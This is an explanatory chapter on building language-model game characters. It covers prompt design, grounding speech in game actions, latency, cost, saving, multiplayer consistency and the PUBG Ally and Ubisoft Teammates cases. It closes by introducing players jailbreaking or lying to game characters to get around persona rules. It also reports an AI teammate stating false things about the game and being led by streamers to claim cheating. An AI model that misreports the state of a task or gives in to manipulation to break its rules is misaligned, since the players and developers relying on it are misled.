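*Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025) compared a long prompt with a short one in a detective game. The player questions two suspects, Mark and Sarah, and shares theories with a senior detective, the Interviewer. The language model GPT-4o wrote the dialogue for all three. The long prompt specified traits, histories, speech styles and changes of mood, such as Mark becoming defensive if the player accused him of lying. The short prompt only outlined the roles. Ten people played both versions, five in each order, without knowing how they differed.

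Their answers to 28 questions showed no reliable difference between the long prompt, rated 4.28 out of 5 on average, and the short one, rated 4.07. Players described the long-prompt version as steady but sometimes "on-rails", and the short-prompt version as livelier but sometimes confusing. Ten players are too few to rule out a modest effect, and delays and speech-recognition errors may have hidden one. Still, newcomers may not notice the difference when a studio spends weeks lengthening a prompt.

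Figueiredo and Elumeze then compared the long prompt with a redesigned one that a program assembled at each turn from retrieved background and the rules that applied at that moment. GPT-4o graded the answers to 60 scripted inputs, 20 for each character, on scales from 1 to 4. On average, the redesign scored lower for variety (2.83 against 3.08) and relevance (2.93 against 3.28). The effect seemed to depend on the role. The Interviewer, who hands out the task and the facts of the case, became more consistent, while Mark, who has to improvise an alibi, became less varied and less believable. The results for Sarah are unclear, because the paper's text reports a loss for both suspects but a summary table lists hers as neutral.

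The role effect is plausible but weakly supported, because the same model wrote and graded the answers and nobody played the redesigned version. In the market town, applying it would mean requiring the guard to use exact wording when explaining the weapons law, and giving the shopkeeper more freedom with gossip than with prices.

Shortening a prompt can also help. *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs* (2025), an entry in the merchant contest, reports steadier dialogue after trimming the persona and removing unneeded tools. It also corrected the model's output afterwards, so the shorter prompt may explain only part of the improvement.

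### Structured facts, fine-tuning and approved lines

Longer instructions can't supply a fact that changes during play. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Conditioning*, had this problem with a coach that advises players between matches. With a prompt alone, the coach recommended pets that the player didn't own, apologised that pets the player did own were missing, and kept repeating the same advice. They moved these decisions into ordinary code. A separate model call lists what the player's request requires, and the code compares the list with the player's pets. If a required pet is missing, the code stops the coach from praising the team as complete and requires an explanation. The code also records each recommendation and blocks it on the next turn, much as Dill and colleagues block a recently used gesture.

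Human annotators checked about 1,000 replies from 200 conversations. With a prompt and no tools, 20.0 per cent of conversations were free of errors about the player's situation. The figure was 26.5 per cent for an agent that could look things up and 83.5 per cent for the full system. The last part added, a record of past advice, produced the largest gain, from 56.5 to 83.5 per cent, though it might have added less without the earlier parts. The developers were testing their own product, but all the versions used the same language model, so a better model can't explain the gain.

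Even this system's mistakes add up. It got 96.7 per cent of replies right, which gives a five-reply conversation about an 85 per cent chance of containing no errors, close to what the annotators found. If errors were independent, the chance for a fifty-reply conversation would be below 20 per cent.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the character's speech. About a third of the studies that Mian and colleagues reviewed used it. It suits traits that never change, such as the shopkeeper's dry manner, and leaves more of the prompt free for facts. It is a poor way to store a price, because the model would need retraining whenever the price changed. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* follows this division, training the persona into a small model and supplying facts from memory.

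The strictest control is to have the model write the character's lines before the game is released. Mian and colleagues describe BPST, a system in which a language model drafts several emotional versions of each branch of a conversation. After the developers approve these, a simple learning program chooses among them during play based on the player's responses. The shopkeeper can't invent a lantern because none of the approved lines mentions one.

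An editor can read every line prepared for one shopkeeper, but this gets harder as the number of characters grows. Thirty topics in four tones with three wordings each make 360 lines, or perhaps 7,000 words, which takes under an hour to read. Fifty such characters need 18,000 lines. If the player asks about a topic the lines don't cover, the shopkeeper can give only a general reply. A studio could therefore use approved lines for information the player must get right, such as directions to the gate and the terms of a quest, and let the model generate small talk, such as remarks about the weather.

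## Turning language into actions the game can carry out

When the market guard tells a player "I'll open the gate for you", the gate opens only if the game also runs the code for opening that gate, on behalf of a character who is allowed to open it. Translating a language model's output into something the game can run is called *action grounding*.

Developers give the model a list of actions to choose from, let it call functions whose arguments the game checks, or match its free text to the nearest action in a library. These methods work better than searching for keywords. A game that searched a guard's lines for "open" and "gate" would open the gate when he swore never to open it at night, and leave it shut when he said "Off you go, then".

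### Choosing from a list

Suppose a traveller arrives at the gate after dark. The game uses the world state to work out what the guard could do and adds the options to the prompt: open the gate, question the traveller, blow the horn or keep watch. If the gate is already open, the game leaves out the option to open it. The model then returns one of the listed options. As with a trained policy, the program can enforce the list by setting the probability of any other output to zero.

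A language model choosing from a list of actions may still choose badly. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) had a language model pick tactics while trained policies did the fighting. The model picked "Surround" in 83.8 per cent of 2,430 choices, whatever the opponent was like. Against aggressive opponents, this did more harm than good.

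Lists also grow quickly. The market town has 50 characters and 200 objects, so a guard whose 12 actions could each apply to any of them would need a 3,000-line list in the prompt.

### Functions with checked arguments

Function calling avoids the long list by separating the action from its target. The developer gives the model each function's name and arguments, such as "sell" with an item, a quantity and a total price. The model returns a function name and argument values, and ordinary code checks them before anything changes in the game. *F.A.C.U.L.* (2025) describes an AI companion for a commercial shooter that similarly splits players' commands into an action and a target. A small model does this quickly and attaches a confidence score, and a larger language model supports it.

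At the market stall, a rope costs 8 coins, there are four left, and the shopkeeper may take up to a tenth off. The check might treat four calls like this:

| Call from the model | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 1 lantern for 12 coins | There are no lanterns on the stall | No sale |
| Sell 5 ropes for 40 coins | There are only 4 ropes | No sale |
| Sell 3 ropes for 20 coins | The full price is 24, so the minimum is 21.6 | No sale |
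| Sell 3 ropes for 22 coins | Stock and price are fine, and the player has 30 coins | The game moves the ropes and the coins |

Moving these rules from the persona prompt into code lets the game enforce them even when the model's output breaks them. The game can also send the model the reason for a refusal, so that the shopkeeper's next line gives 22 coins as the lowest price.

The check catches only calls that break a rule. If the player asks for two ropes and the model returns a sale of three for 24 coins, the call passes because every argument is valid. When a mistake would matter to the player, the game can show the terms in its own window and wait for a click before completing the action.

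### The guard says the gate is open

The traveller asks the guard to open the gate, and the model returns a call to "open gate" together with the line "There, it's open". The game shows the line at once, but its check on the action then fails because another guard has barred the gate from the tower. The player sees a shut gate after the guard has said it is open. The same mismatch occurs if the model writes the line but leaves out the call. If the program then saves the line as a memory, the error will carry over into the guard's later conversations.

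To prevent this, the game has to do things in the right order:

1. The model names an action.
2. The code checks that the guard has the key, is standing close enough, and is dealing with a gate that is shut and unbarred.
3. The engine plays the animation and changes the gate.
4. The code reads the gate's state again.
5. The guard speaks about the result.

The fourth step is needed because an animation can look successful without changing the player's inventory, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes. Similarly, a gate can swing open on screen while the world state still lists it as shut, and then other characters won't walk through it.

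If the check fails, the game uses a *fallback*, a safe action or line that a writer has prepared. The guard might shake his head and say that the gate stays shut tonight. The fallback has to be possible in nearly any situation, and it shouldn't move a quest forward.

Waiting for the result before writing the line means calling the model twice, which makes the player wait longer. A studio can avoid the second call by having the model write a success line and a failure line together, then showing the one that matches the result. It can also have the guard begin with "Let me see to the gate", which doesn't promise that the gate will open.

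Some claims a character makes have no action attached. If the guard says he has already told the captain about the player, there is no function call for the game to check, and the player may go to the captain, who has heard nothing. The game could require a matching record for every claim about a past event, but it would first have to recognise such claims in free text.

### Matching free text to 378 actions

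The model can describe an action in its own words, and a program then looks for the closest match in a library of authored actions. *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this method in a live game. The game is a multiplayer social world made by Kotoko AI, where the researchers work. Each character belongs to a player who is online. The character acts by itself about every 40 seconds or when something happens to it. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout.

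The library holds 378 actions: 258 for talking, 90 for gestures towards another character and 30 for things a character does alone. Each action contains everything the engine needs, such as an animation, a movement and a change in the relationship between two characters. When one character addresses another, the model outputs a talk action and a gesture, and the program finds the closest entry in the library for each. For a solo action, the program matches a free-form description directly to an entry.

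To find the nearest entry, the program turns phrases into lists of numbers, as Smallville's memory search did. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*, *a*·*b* ÷ (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Before matching, the program removes actions that contradict the character's mood, so a happy character can't sulk. If the best score is below 0.3, the character performs a safe default action.

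Guo and colleagues tested the matcher on 100 phrases. One person judged whether each match was a reasonable reading of the phrase:

| Type of action | Actions in library | Test phrases | Best match acceptable | Acceptable match in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 258 | 45 | 87% | 96% |
| Solo | 30 | 25 | 84% | 84% |
| Gesture | 90 | 30 | 63% | 77% |

The talk errors show that two phrases can be about the same subject but mean different things. "Comfort a friend who seems sad" was matched to an action for expressing sadness. A guard with this fault could close the gate when he meant to open it, since both actions are about the gate. The judge also wrongly accepted "Express disagreement/disapproval" as a match for expressing agreement at least once. Marking that match wrong would lower the talk score from 87 to 84 per cent.

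All four solo errors came from deliberately impossible requests, such as flying or breathing fire, which the fallback is meant to handle. Only "Teleport to a different dimension" triggered it, scoring 0.248 against "Jump", just under the threshold. The other three scored above the threshold and made the character do something irrelevant.

The gesture errors were worse. A warm smile became an intimate gesture, a pat on the shoulder became a touch on the neck, and "take a photo with them" matched an action for photographing the other character naked. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because the score measures how similar two phrases are, not whether the action is appropriate. "Blow a kiss at them" matched an action for running a thumb across the other character's lips with a score of 0.71, and the average score for gestures was 0.68. A threshold high enough to reject that match would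 also have rejected a large share of the other gesture matches. Talk actions had a lower average score, 0.64, although far more of those matches were right.

The researchers then removed the 20 most explicit gestures and repeated the test, expecting accuracy to improve, but it fell from 63 to 53 per cent. Some of the removed actions involved grabbing another character's body, and the judge had accepted them as matches for phrases like "push them away forcefully". Without them, the program selected milder intimate gestures that fitted less well. The drop is three phrases out of 30, so it may not mean much. The filter is still worth having because the program can't select an action that isn't in the library, but it doesn't ensure that the program selects a suitable action from those that remain. Guo and colleagues suggest sorting gestures into families and choosing the family first. For the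 market guard, a designer could leave out every intimate gesture.

Gestures matter less than talk in this game because the talk action conveys the main meaning and the game can leave the gesture out. But if the game includes both and their errors are independent, both are right only about 55 per cent of the time (0.87 × 0.63).

The percentages are rough because, with 30 phrases, the true rate for gestures could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 78 per cent. The researchers wrote the phrases themselves, knowing what was in the library, and say this may make the results optimistic. None came from real players or from the model's output in the live game. Other games would have different libraries, and a matcher trained on near misses might do much better.

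### Ending a conversation between characters

An action that works can still cause trouble if it triggers another. If the baker greets the guard and each reply prompts another, the two can keep talking while the thief steals the bread. Each reply also requires another call to the model.

*Bounded Autonomy* limits these chains by numbering each event. An event that a player or the system triggers counts as 0, a character's own unprompted action as 1, the first reply as 2, the reply to that as 3, and so on. The chance that a character replies to an event numbered *s* is

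P(*s*) = max(0, 1 − 0.2(*s* − 1))

To find the chance that a single chain continues past a given event, we multiply the chances up to that point:

| Latest event (*s*) | Chance of a reply | Chance that the chain continues past this event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.192 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues ran 20 trials with the limit and 20 without, each starting with one social event in a room of five characters. Every trial without the limit ran until it reached a safety cap at depth 10, while those with it all ended earlier, at a mean depth of 4.4 and a maximum of 6. The result was the same with other pairs of characters and with a friendly opening instead of a debate. With the limit, the share of events that characters started unprompted also rose from 61.5 to 77.3 per cent.

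Depth means the number of the last event, so a depth of 4.4 corresponds to about 3.4 replies. Based on the table, a single chain should reach an average depth of only 3.5 (2 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.192 + 0.038). The most likely reason is that several chains can run at once in a room of five, and each trial's depth is that of its deepest chain. The deepest of three independent chains would average 4.4.

The 20 natural endings were certain in advance, because the formula gives a zero chance of a reply to event 6. The trials without the limit are more informative, because they show that these characters didn't end a conversation by themselves within ten steps. Those trials were capped at ten steps, so it is unknown whether the characters would have stopped later. A fixed limit of four replies would also have ended every chain. The random version varies the length, which may look more natural, but nobody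 has tested whether players notice.

The formula also doesn't account for what the characters are discussing, so if the guard is questioning a suspect, the conversation may stop just before the confession. A designer could exempt conversations that a quest depends on and give them a written ending.

### Nudging a character

Players in this game own their characters, which can also act by themselves. A player can trigger an action from a fixed set or *whisper* a short suggestion, such as complimenting somebody on an achievement, for the character to interpret. The whisper takes priority over anything else the character is responding to. If it concerns another character, the model is guided by it when picking actions and writing the line. If it concerns the character alone, the program matches the player's words directly to the 30 solo actions instead of having the model choose.

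A single evaluator judged that the character followed the direction suggested by the whisper in 26 of 30 test cases, all written by the researchers. Five of those 26 were only partial successes where, for instance, the line fitted but the gesture didn't. All 20 whispers about other characters worked at least partly, but only six of the ten solo ones did. In five further tests, the researchers replaced a whisper with its opposite and kept everything else the same. The character's behaviour changed direction each time, so the whisper does steer the character. The study doesn't compare whispers with direct commands, which players might prefer.

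Whispering advice suits a character that belongs to the player. In the market town, it would suit a hired porter better than the guard, because every thief would advise the guard to ignore thefts.

### When no authored action fits

The solo whispers failed because the library had no suitable action. A studio can add more actions, but players will always think of something else. The alternative is to let the model write new game code while people play.

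*Opportunities and Challenges for Runtime Behavior Generation in Games* presents GROMIT, a 2024 system that generates new behaviour while a game is running. When a player does something for which the game has no response, GROMIT describes the scene to a language model, compiles the code it returns and adds that code to the game without a developer seeing it first. In one demonstration, players combined spells into new ones, and in another, they solved an escape room by using one object on another in ways nobody had programmed. At best, GROMIT produced working behaviour 85 per cent of the time in games designed with it in mind. The team also interviewed developers (13, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*), who were interested but worried about quality, their player communities' expectations and fitting the system into their existing work.

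The game can discard code that doesn't compile, but code that runs and does the wrong thing is harder to catch. *An Exploratory Case Study of LLM-Assisted Refactoring and Gameplay Feature Generation* (2026) describes an example from ordinary development, in which a language model added cars that a running character could land on. The automatic tests passed, but when somebody played the game, the character landed incorrectly. With a system like GROMIT, the fault would have reached the player because nobody would have had time to check the code first.

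*Real-Time World Crafting* (2025) takes a middle way by having the model write in a small language made up of operations that developers have already checked. If the result is unusable, the player sees a harmless "fizzle" and the game continues. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) goes further for a turn-based dungeon game whose scripts can call 55 functions. At each step, the system allows only text that can still lead to a valid script. Every completed script is guaranteed to run to the end without errors, but the language has to be less expressive. Generating the script may itself never finish, so a game would need a time limit and a fallback.

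Neither method guarantees a fair or sensible result. A spell that kills everyone in the dungeon can run without errors. For the market guard, the important choice is which functions the code may use. Code that can change the gate's state directly can skip the checks for the key and the bar, but if it can only call the existing "open gate" function, those checks still apply whatever else the script does.

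### PUBG Ally, a teammate that talks

The clearest case from a commercial game is PUBG Ally. The South Korean publisher Krafton tested it in *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, an online shooter in which players land on an island and fight until one team is left. In the second half of June 2026, players could pair up with Ella, an AI teammate they spoke to through a microphone.

Two members of Krafton's team explain the design in NVIDIA's *Q&A*. A small language model on the player's own computer interprets what the player wants, chooses Ella's actions and writes her speech. A behaviour tree carries out the actions and handles everything that can't wait for the model, such as aiming. The team spent much of its effort deciding which tasks each should handle.

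Krafton also limited Ella to one map and one mode, with a fixed catalogue that separates the items she can use from those she can only recognise and those that don't exist there. To check the state of the game, the model calls observation tools, which return short descriptions taken from the engine's data, such as Ella's weapon, ammunition and health. The model is instructed in its prompt to treat these descriptions as the only truth about the current match, and its training encouraged it to call the tools again instead of relying on earlier turns.

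Krafton's AI chief, Lee Kang-wook, says in Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* that keeping speech and action consistent was still the hardest technical problem. The company rented internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of the AI teammate. Its own formula for a good teammate, based on measurements of dialogue and action, ranked the versions very differently from how the testers did, so the team adjusted the formula to match what players valued.

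Reviewers of the beta ran into the kind of mismatch the design was meant to prevent. A writer for PCGamesN says that Ella marked an enemy more than 200 metres away, but when told to attack, she replied that there were no enemies in sight, though the writer could see them. Later, Ella reported that a crate of supplies was gone, and the writer found it untouched. NoFrag, a French site, found her slow to react and her advice irrelevant, and mentions that streamers got her to claim she was using a cheat to see through walls. These are individual players' impressions and don't show how common the errors were.

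They don't reveal the cause either, but the design allows such errors. The code that marks an enemy may test visibility differently from the tool that describes the scene to the model. An observation can be correct when the model requests it but out of date when Ella speaks a few seconds later. The model can also misstate a correct description. The interview mentions no check that compares the finished sentence with the engine's data before the player hears it.

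Krafton's published results so far concern whether players liked Ella. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* cites a later paper from the company that covers nearly 39,000 sessions, in which positive answers about recommending Ally were ahead by 25.1 points. That is encouraging for a first attempt, but players can recommend a teammate who is sometimes wrong about the enemy. In July, a Krafton research director described the beta as a check on whether current AI could run in a live game at all, and said the company was still discussing what to use it for (정, 2026, *게임 만드는 AI, 핵 잡고 유저와 전장까지 뛴다*). Krafton's talk on 10 November 2026, *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), is due to cover lessons from training, evaluation and live deployment, but its abstract gives no figures.

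## Answering in time, at a cost the game can bear

If a player shouts "Shut the gate!" as a thief runs towards it, the guard has a second or so to start moving. *Latency* is the delay between a player's input and the character's visible or audible response. In a spoken exchange it builds up over five stages, shown here with invented but plausible times:

| Stage | Each stage waits for the one before | Stages overlap |
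|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition turns the recording into text | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| The language model processes the prompt | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| The model generates the reply | 1.0 s | 0.25 s |
| Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |
| The engine starts the animation | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| **Delay before the guard responds** | **2.5 s** | **1.35 s** |

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model can process many tokens of a prompt at once, but it generates a reply one token at a time, so a 40-token reply takes a second at 40 tokens per second. With streaming, shown in the right-hand column, the program passes on the first ten tokens after a quarter of a second, and the player hears them while the model generates the rest. The longest stage is then processing the prompt, so shortening the prompt saves the most time.

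The program also has to detect when the player has stopped talking. In the PUBG Ally beta, players held down a key while they spoke and released it to send the message. With an open microphone, the program has to wait for a pause, which adds to the delay. Videos of such characters can hide this delay. Kalogiros (2026), in *I Built an AI Companion That Actually Plays With You*, notes that popular demos often cut between the player's question and the character's reply.

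### From three seconds to one and a half

The best-documented attempt to shorten the wait is Teammates, a short first-person shooter level that Ubisoft (2025) describes as an experimental research project. The player gives spoken orders to two squad members, Pablo and Sofia. According to Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026), the characters at first took more than three seconds to respond. Maxime Sazadaly, a machine-learning engineer on the project, said that even when the action is correct, "you won't have a perception of intelligence just because it takes so long". The team aimed for under two seconds and reached 1.5 with three changes.

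The team switched to faster models for recognising speech, generating replies and synthesising voices. It also began streaming the model's output, so the game passes the first complete command to the character's behaviour tree while the model is still generating the rest. If the player tells Pablo to take cover behind a car and hold his fire, Pablo can start running before the model has generated the command to hold fire. Finally, the team shortened the prompts, which ran to more than 10,000 tokens, by 30 per cent by removing repeated names and data. Computer Weekly gives only the combined result, so we don't know which change helped most.

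The drawback of streaming is that the character acts on part of a reply. The market guard can safely start walking towards the gate, since he can always turn back, but a sale should wait until the game has received and checked the whole reply. Streamed speech also brings back the problem of the guard who says the gate is open before the game has tried to open it.

Some replies can also take much longer than the typical 1.5 seconds. In GamesBeat's *Ubisoft's 'Teammates' demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025), Tommy Thompson, who runs a conference on game AI, says that the characters sometimes answered reasonably quickly and sometimes took a couple of seconds. He blames the launch of Google's Gemini 3, which had put a heavy load on the demo's servers. Ubisoft may have improved the system since then, but it can't control how busy a supplier's servers are. If one reply in twenty is slow,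 a player who talks to characters fifty times in an evening will notice two or three slow replies.

Ubisoft's figure is shorter than the 2.6 to 15 seconds that Mian and colleagues found for cloud models, but the comparison is weak because that range comes from only three systems, which did different jobs. The slowest ran a story game in which 40 per cent of participants named the delay as a problem. The fastest was GROMIT, which writes game code rather than speech. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o cut GROMIT's time from 5.6 to 2.6 seconds in one game and from 10.6 to 5.2 in another.

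### On a server or on the player's machine

A cloud model runs on a supplier's servers, and a local model runs on the player's device. Krafton tried cloud models for PUBG Ally and told NVIDIA that network delay and the model's processing time often made replies too slow for a firefight. A local model with two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave more predictable response times.

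But a local model has to share the graphics chip with the game. At 60 frames per second, the chip has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. If drawing the frame takes 14 milliseconds, the model gets the remaining 2.7, or 16 per cent of the chip's time, and a reply that would take one second on an idle chip takes about six. If simpler graphics cut the drawing time to 10 milliseconds, the same reply takes 2.5 seconds. This calculation is simplified, but PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026) likewise advise players to lower their graphics settings or resolution if their teammate Ella seems slow to respond.

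The model also needs memory. Ubisoft built a local version of Teammates around Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. It takes up 4 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality at the lower setting. The prompt and the speech models need memory too. Ubisoft ran this version on the RTX 4090 and 5090, two of the most powerful graphics cards sold to consumers.

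PUBG's notice says the minimum for Krafton's PUBG Ally was an RTX 2080 Ti or 3060 with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, plus 16 gigabytes of system memory. 정 (2026) reports that it needed an RTX 4070 or better, but the notice lists that card only as recommended. The need for an NVIDIA RTX card excluded everyone on a console or with another maker's card.

Older machines can run large models if they do nothing else. Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model* describes a hobby project that fits a language model and speech models into 5.2 of the console's 8 gigabytes of memory. It generates about 22 tokens per second in spoken conversation. That would be fast enough for a shopkeeper character, but the console isn't running a game at the same time.

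Small models tend to be worse at playing a character. The makers of *Killer on Board*, a mystery game, found a local model with three billion parameters too weak to give characters distinct personalities, according to Mian and colleagues. None of the 42 studies measured how quality changes with model size on the same task, so a studio has to test this for its own characters. Narrowing a small model's job helps. Krafton, for example, had a larger model produce good examples for one map and one mode, then trained the small model on them. Kroes (2025) built a series of prototypes on local models for a master's thesis, *The Socio-Cognitive NPC Interaction Ladder*, and also concluded that games need specialised models rather than general ones.

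The choice also affects who can see the conversations. With a cloud model, the player's words leave the machine, which brings duties under privacy law, especially if children play. The studio can keep records of what the guard says, find when he began insulting visitors, and correct the prompt for everyone at once. With a local model, the conversation can stay on the player's machine, but the studio learns of the insults only if the game sends reports or a player complains. It then has to release a patch, and players who are offline keep the old version. Ubisoft's developers can use either kind of model through a common interface, so a studio could test characters in the cloud and release them with a local model. It would have to repeat the tests with the local model, because the two won't behave alike.

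Several companies now sell tools for AI characters that run on the player's device. In October 2026, Studio Atelico opened early access to an engine that runs language models, speech and character behaviour inside the game (Takahashi, 2026, *Studio Atelico launches AI engine built to run on-device inside games*). The company claims that this removes server costs and network delays and keeps player data on the device. It also claims that its scheduler lets the AI run beside the graphics without competing for the chip or lowering the frame rate (PocketGamer.biz, *Studio Atelico launches on-device AI engine for game developers*). A scheduler can decide which task runs first, but it can't create more processing time, so replies would have to come more slowly on a busy chip. Atelico's own game, *Bobium Brawlers*, is a weak test of the company's claim because a short wait does little harm in a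 turn-based card and dice game. Creative Bloq notes that the company hasn't named a game that uses the engine's character memory system.

### What fifty million calls cost

Mian and colleagues imagine a game with one million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with its characters. That makes 50 million calls to the model every day, or about 580 per second on average and more in the evening. None of their 42 studies worked out what this would cost.

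Suppose each prompt has 3,000 tokens and each reply has 50, and the supplier charges an illustrative $0.10 per million prompt tokens and $0.40 per million generated tokens. The prompts then total 150 billion tokens a day and cost $15,000, while the replies total 2.5 billion and cost $1,000. Together they cost $16,000 a day, or about $5.8 million a year.

| Change | Calls per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
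| None | 50 million | $16,000 |
| Reuse 2,000 tokens of each prompt at a tenth of the price | 50 million | $7,000 |
| Use a smaller model at half the price | 50 million | $8,000 |
| Limit each player to 20 exchanges | 20 million | $6,400 |
| All three | 20 million | $1,400 |

The first saving comes from caching, where the supplier stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them. Each token's calculation depends on the tokens before it, so the supplier can reuse only the part before the first difference from the stored prompt. If the shopkeeper's prompt opens with the time of day, almost nothing can be reused, so the persona and rules should come first, and the stock and conversation last. Krafton ordered Ella's prompts this way to save time rather than money, because Ella runs on a local model with no charge per token.

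Limiting how much each player can talk to the characters saves the most money here, but it penalises the players who enjoy the characters most. When a player reaches the limit, the shopkeeper could plausibly say that other customers are waiting. It could also answer routine questions, such as when the stall closes, with prewritten lines that don't count towards the limit.

The actions characters take on their own may cost more than their conversations with players. Kotoko AI's characters act by themselves about every 40 seconds, so if every action needed a model call, each character would make about 90 calls an hour even if no player ever spoke to it.

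A total of $16,000 a day comes to 1.6 cents per player. A player who pays once and returns for 200 evenings therefore costs the studio $3.20. Unless the studio charges a subscription, its most devoted players are its most expensive.

The small studio Easy Fox had trouble paying for AI before it had sold any copies of its game. In its free demo, *Teach My Little Sister How To Drive*, players steer a car by giving spoken instructions to a character, and Google's Gemini processes what they say. According to Tom's Hardware's *Free Steam demo runs up $1,000 daily AI bill*, the number of people playing at once rose from under 10 in late August to a peak of 431 on 1 October. The studio was soon paying more than $1,000 a day and took out a bank loan to keep the demo running.

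Even if the peak of 431 players had lasted all day, that would be about 10 cents per player per hour. It didn't, so the true figure must be higher. At 10 cents, a million people each playing an hour a day would cost $100,000 a day, six times the estimate above. The difference is probably partly because players control everything by voice, so the game calls the model far more often than a shopkeeper would. Easy Fox plans to include the expected cost in the price of the full game and to offer a local model to players with suitable hardware.

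The demo also hit Gemini's usage limits and had to switch to a weaker OpenAI model, which caused delays and misunderstood instructions. A backup model therefore needs the same testing as the main one, since players will be using it on the busiest days.

### Saving a conversation

To save a scripted shopkeeper, a game stores the stock, the coins and perhaps which lines the player has heard. For a generated one, Mian and colleagues add the memories, the conversation history and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. These take up little space, since five thousand exchanges of 400 characters each come to about two megabytes.

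Keeping the saved parts consistent with each other is harder. The guard may arrest a player on Tuesday, and the player may then reload a game saved on Monday. If the guard's memories are on the studio's server and aren't restored too, he greets the player as a convicted thief, although the restored world state contains no arrest. Each saved game therefore needs its own copy of the memories as they were when the game was saved.

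Players can also reload a saved game to get a different answer. Someone who fails to talk down the price of a rope can keep reloading until the shopkeeper gives in. Storing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because changing one word of the request may change the reply. A better approach is for the game's code to choose the lowest acceptable price before the haggling starts and store it in the saved game. Reloading would then change the shopkeeper's wording but not that lowest price.

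### One shopkeeper, many customers

All the systems that Mian and colleagues reviewed assume a single player. In an online town, hundreds of people may talk to the same shopkeeper in one evening. If the shopkeeper has one memory for all of them, it may tell one player what another said in confidence, and a player who convinces it that the north road is closed misleads everyone who asks afterwards. If it has a separate memory for each player, two friends at the stall may hear opposite accounts of the same robbery.

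A workable compromise is to store public facts, such as the robbery and the price of rope, in the world state, and personal matters in a private memory for each player. Both friends then hear the same account, though the shopkeeper may greet only one of them warmly. The game must also recheck shared facts when a player acts. If two players ask for the last rope at the same time, both prompts list one rope, so both replies may offer it. The code should sell it to whoever confirms first and give the other player a prepared apology.

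Local models also make it harder to keep a multiplayer game consistent. If each player's computer runs its own copy of the guard, he may open the gate on one screen and refuse on another, so one machine has to generate his decision and send it to the others. Krafton avoided this problem because Ella belongs to one player, talks only to that player and leaves the match when that player does.

### When the model changes

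A character that depends on a supplier's model can change without the studio touching it. If the supplier updates the model, the same persona prompt may produce a chattier shopkeeper or a harsher guard. The supplier may also withdraw the model. Mian and colleagues found that two of the research systems they reviewed, DEPS and ADAM, relied on model versions that no longer exist. Games already face this problem too. In a patch note on SteamDB, one developer announces that the game's free cloud AI has moved to a new service "yet again", and that its image generation works again after moving to a supplier's new address.

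A studio can ask its supplier for a fixed version and a long notice period, but a local model gives it more control, because nobody can withdraw a file that players already have. But the character then stays the same while the game changes. Ella's knowledge predated an earlier update, so PUBG warned players that she might not know about equipment added since, such as the Tilted Grip and the Hybrid Scope. Retraining would fix that, but the studio would then have to test her again.

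Someone who buys a single-player game today may want to play it in ten years, when the model's supplier and perhaps the studio are gone. If a guard's speech comes only from the cloud, he will no longer be able to talk, and players will be unable to finish the quest that needs his key. The studio can prevent this by including enough written lines for players to complete every quest without the model.

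## Keeping the game's rules beyond the reach of persuasion

The quest that needs the guard's key also breaks if a player can persuade him to hand it over on the first evening. His persona prompt may include a rule against giving it away, but thousands of players will have hours to look for a way around that rule. They can use a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a language model ignore the limits it was given, but many only need to lie to him.

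### Why players lie to guards

Lying is a normal part of role-playing games. A player whose character is a thief plays the part well by telling a guard they are a tax inspector. Other players lie to save time. GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* describes tricks for collecting rewards without helping anybody. The players Bartle calls explorers lie to find out what a character will accept, and some players want a screenshot of a ridiculous conversation. A studio should expect all this from ordinary customers in the first week after release.

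Players were jailbreaking game characters well before that game came out. Of the 42 studies that Mian and colleagues reviewed, only two discuss players' jailbreaks. One analysed players' feedback on *Vaudeville*, a mystery game whose characters run on a language model, which suggests that players were already telling each other about such tricks. The usual remedy is an instruction in the persona prompt, which Mian and colleagues describe as easy to add but weak against players who set out to defeat it.

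The harm from a successful lie depends on what the player gets. If the shopkeeper names the thief too early, the mystery is spoiled only for that player, unless they post the answer. An unearned quest reward lets the player skip part of the game and, in an online game, also puts them ahead of everyone who earned it. Free rope does more harm in a shared economy, where the player can sell it. The most serious case is a false accusation that sends the guard after a stranger, who took no part in the conversation and can't do anything about it.

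### What happened in *Where Winds Meet*

The largest public trial so far is *Where Winds Meet*, a free online role-playing game set in tenth-century China. Its international version launched on 14 November 2025 (PlayStation Blog, 2025). Writers scripted most of the dialogue, but some characters open a chat window where players can type or say anything. A hint above the window describes a goal, such as cheering somebody up. Success raises the player's friendship rank with the character, and characters who have become friends send small gifts every week.

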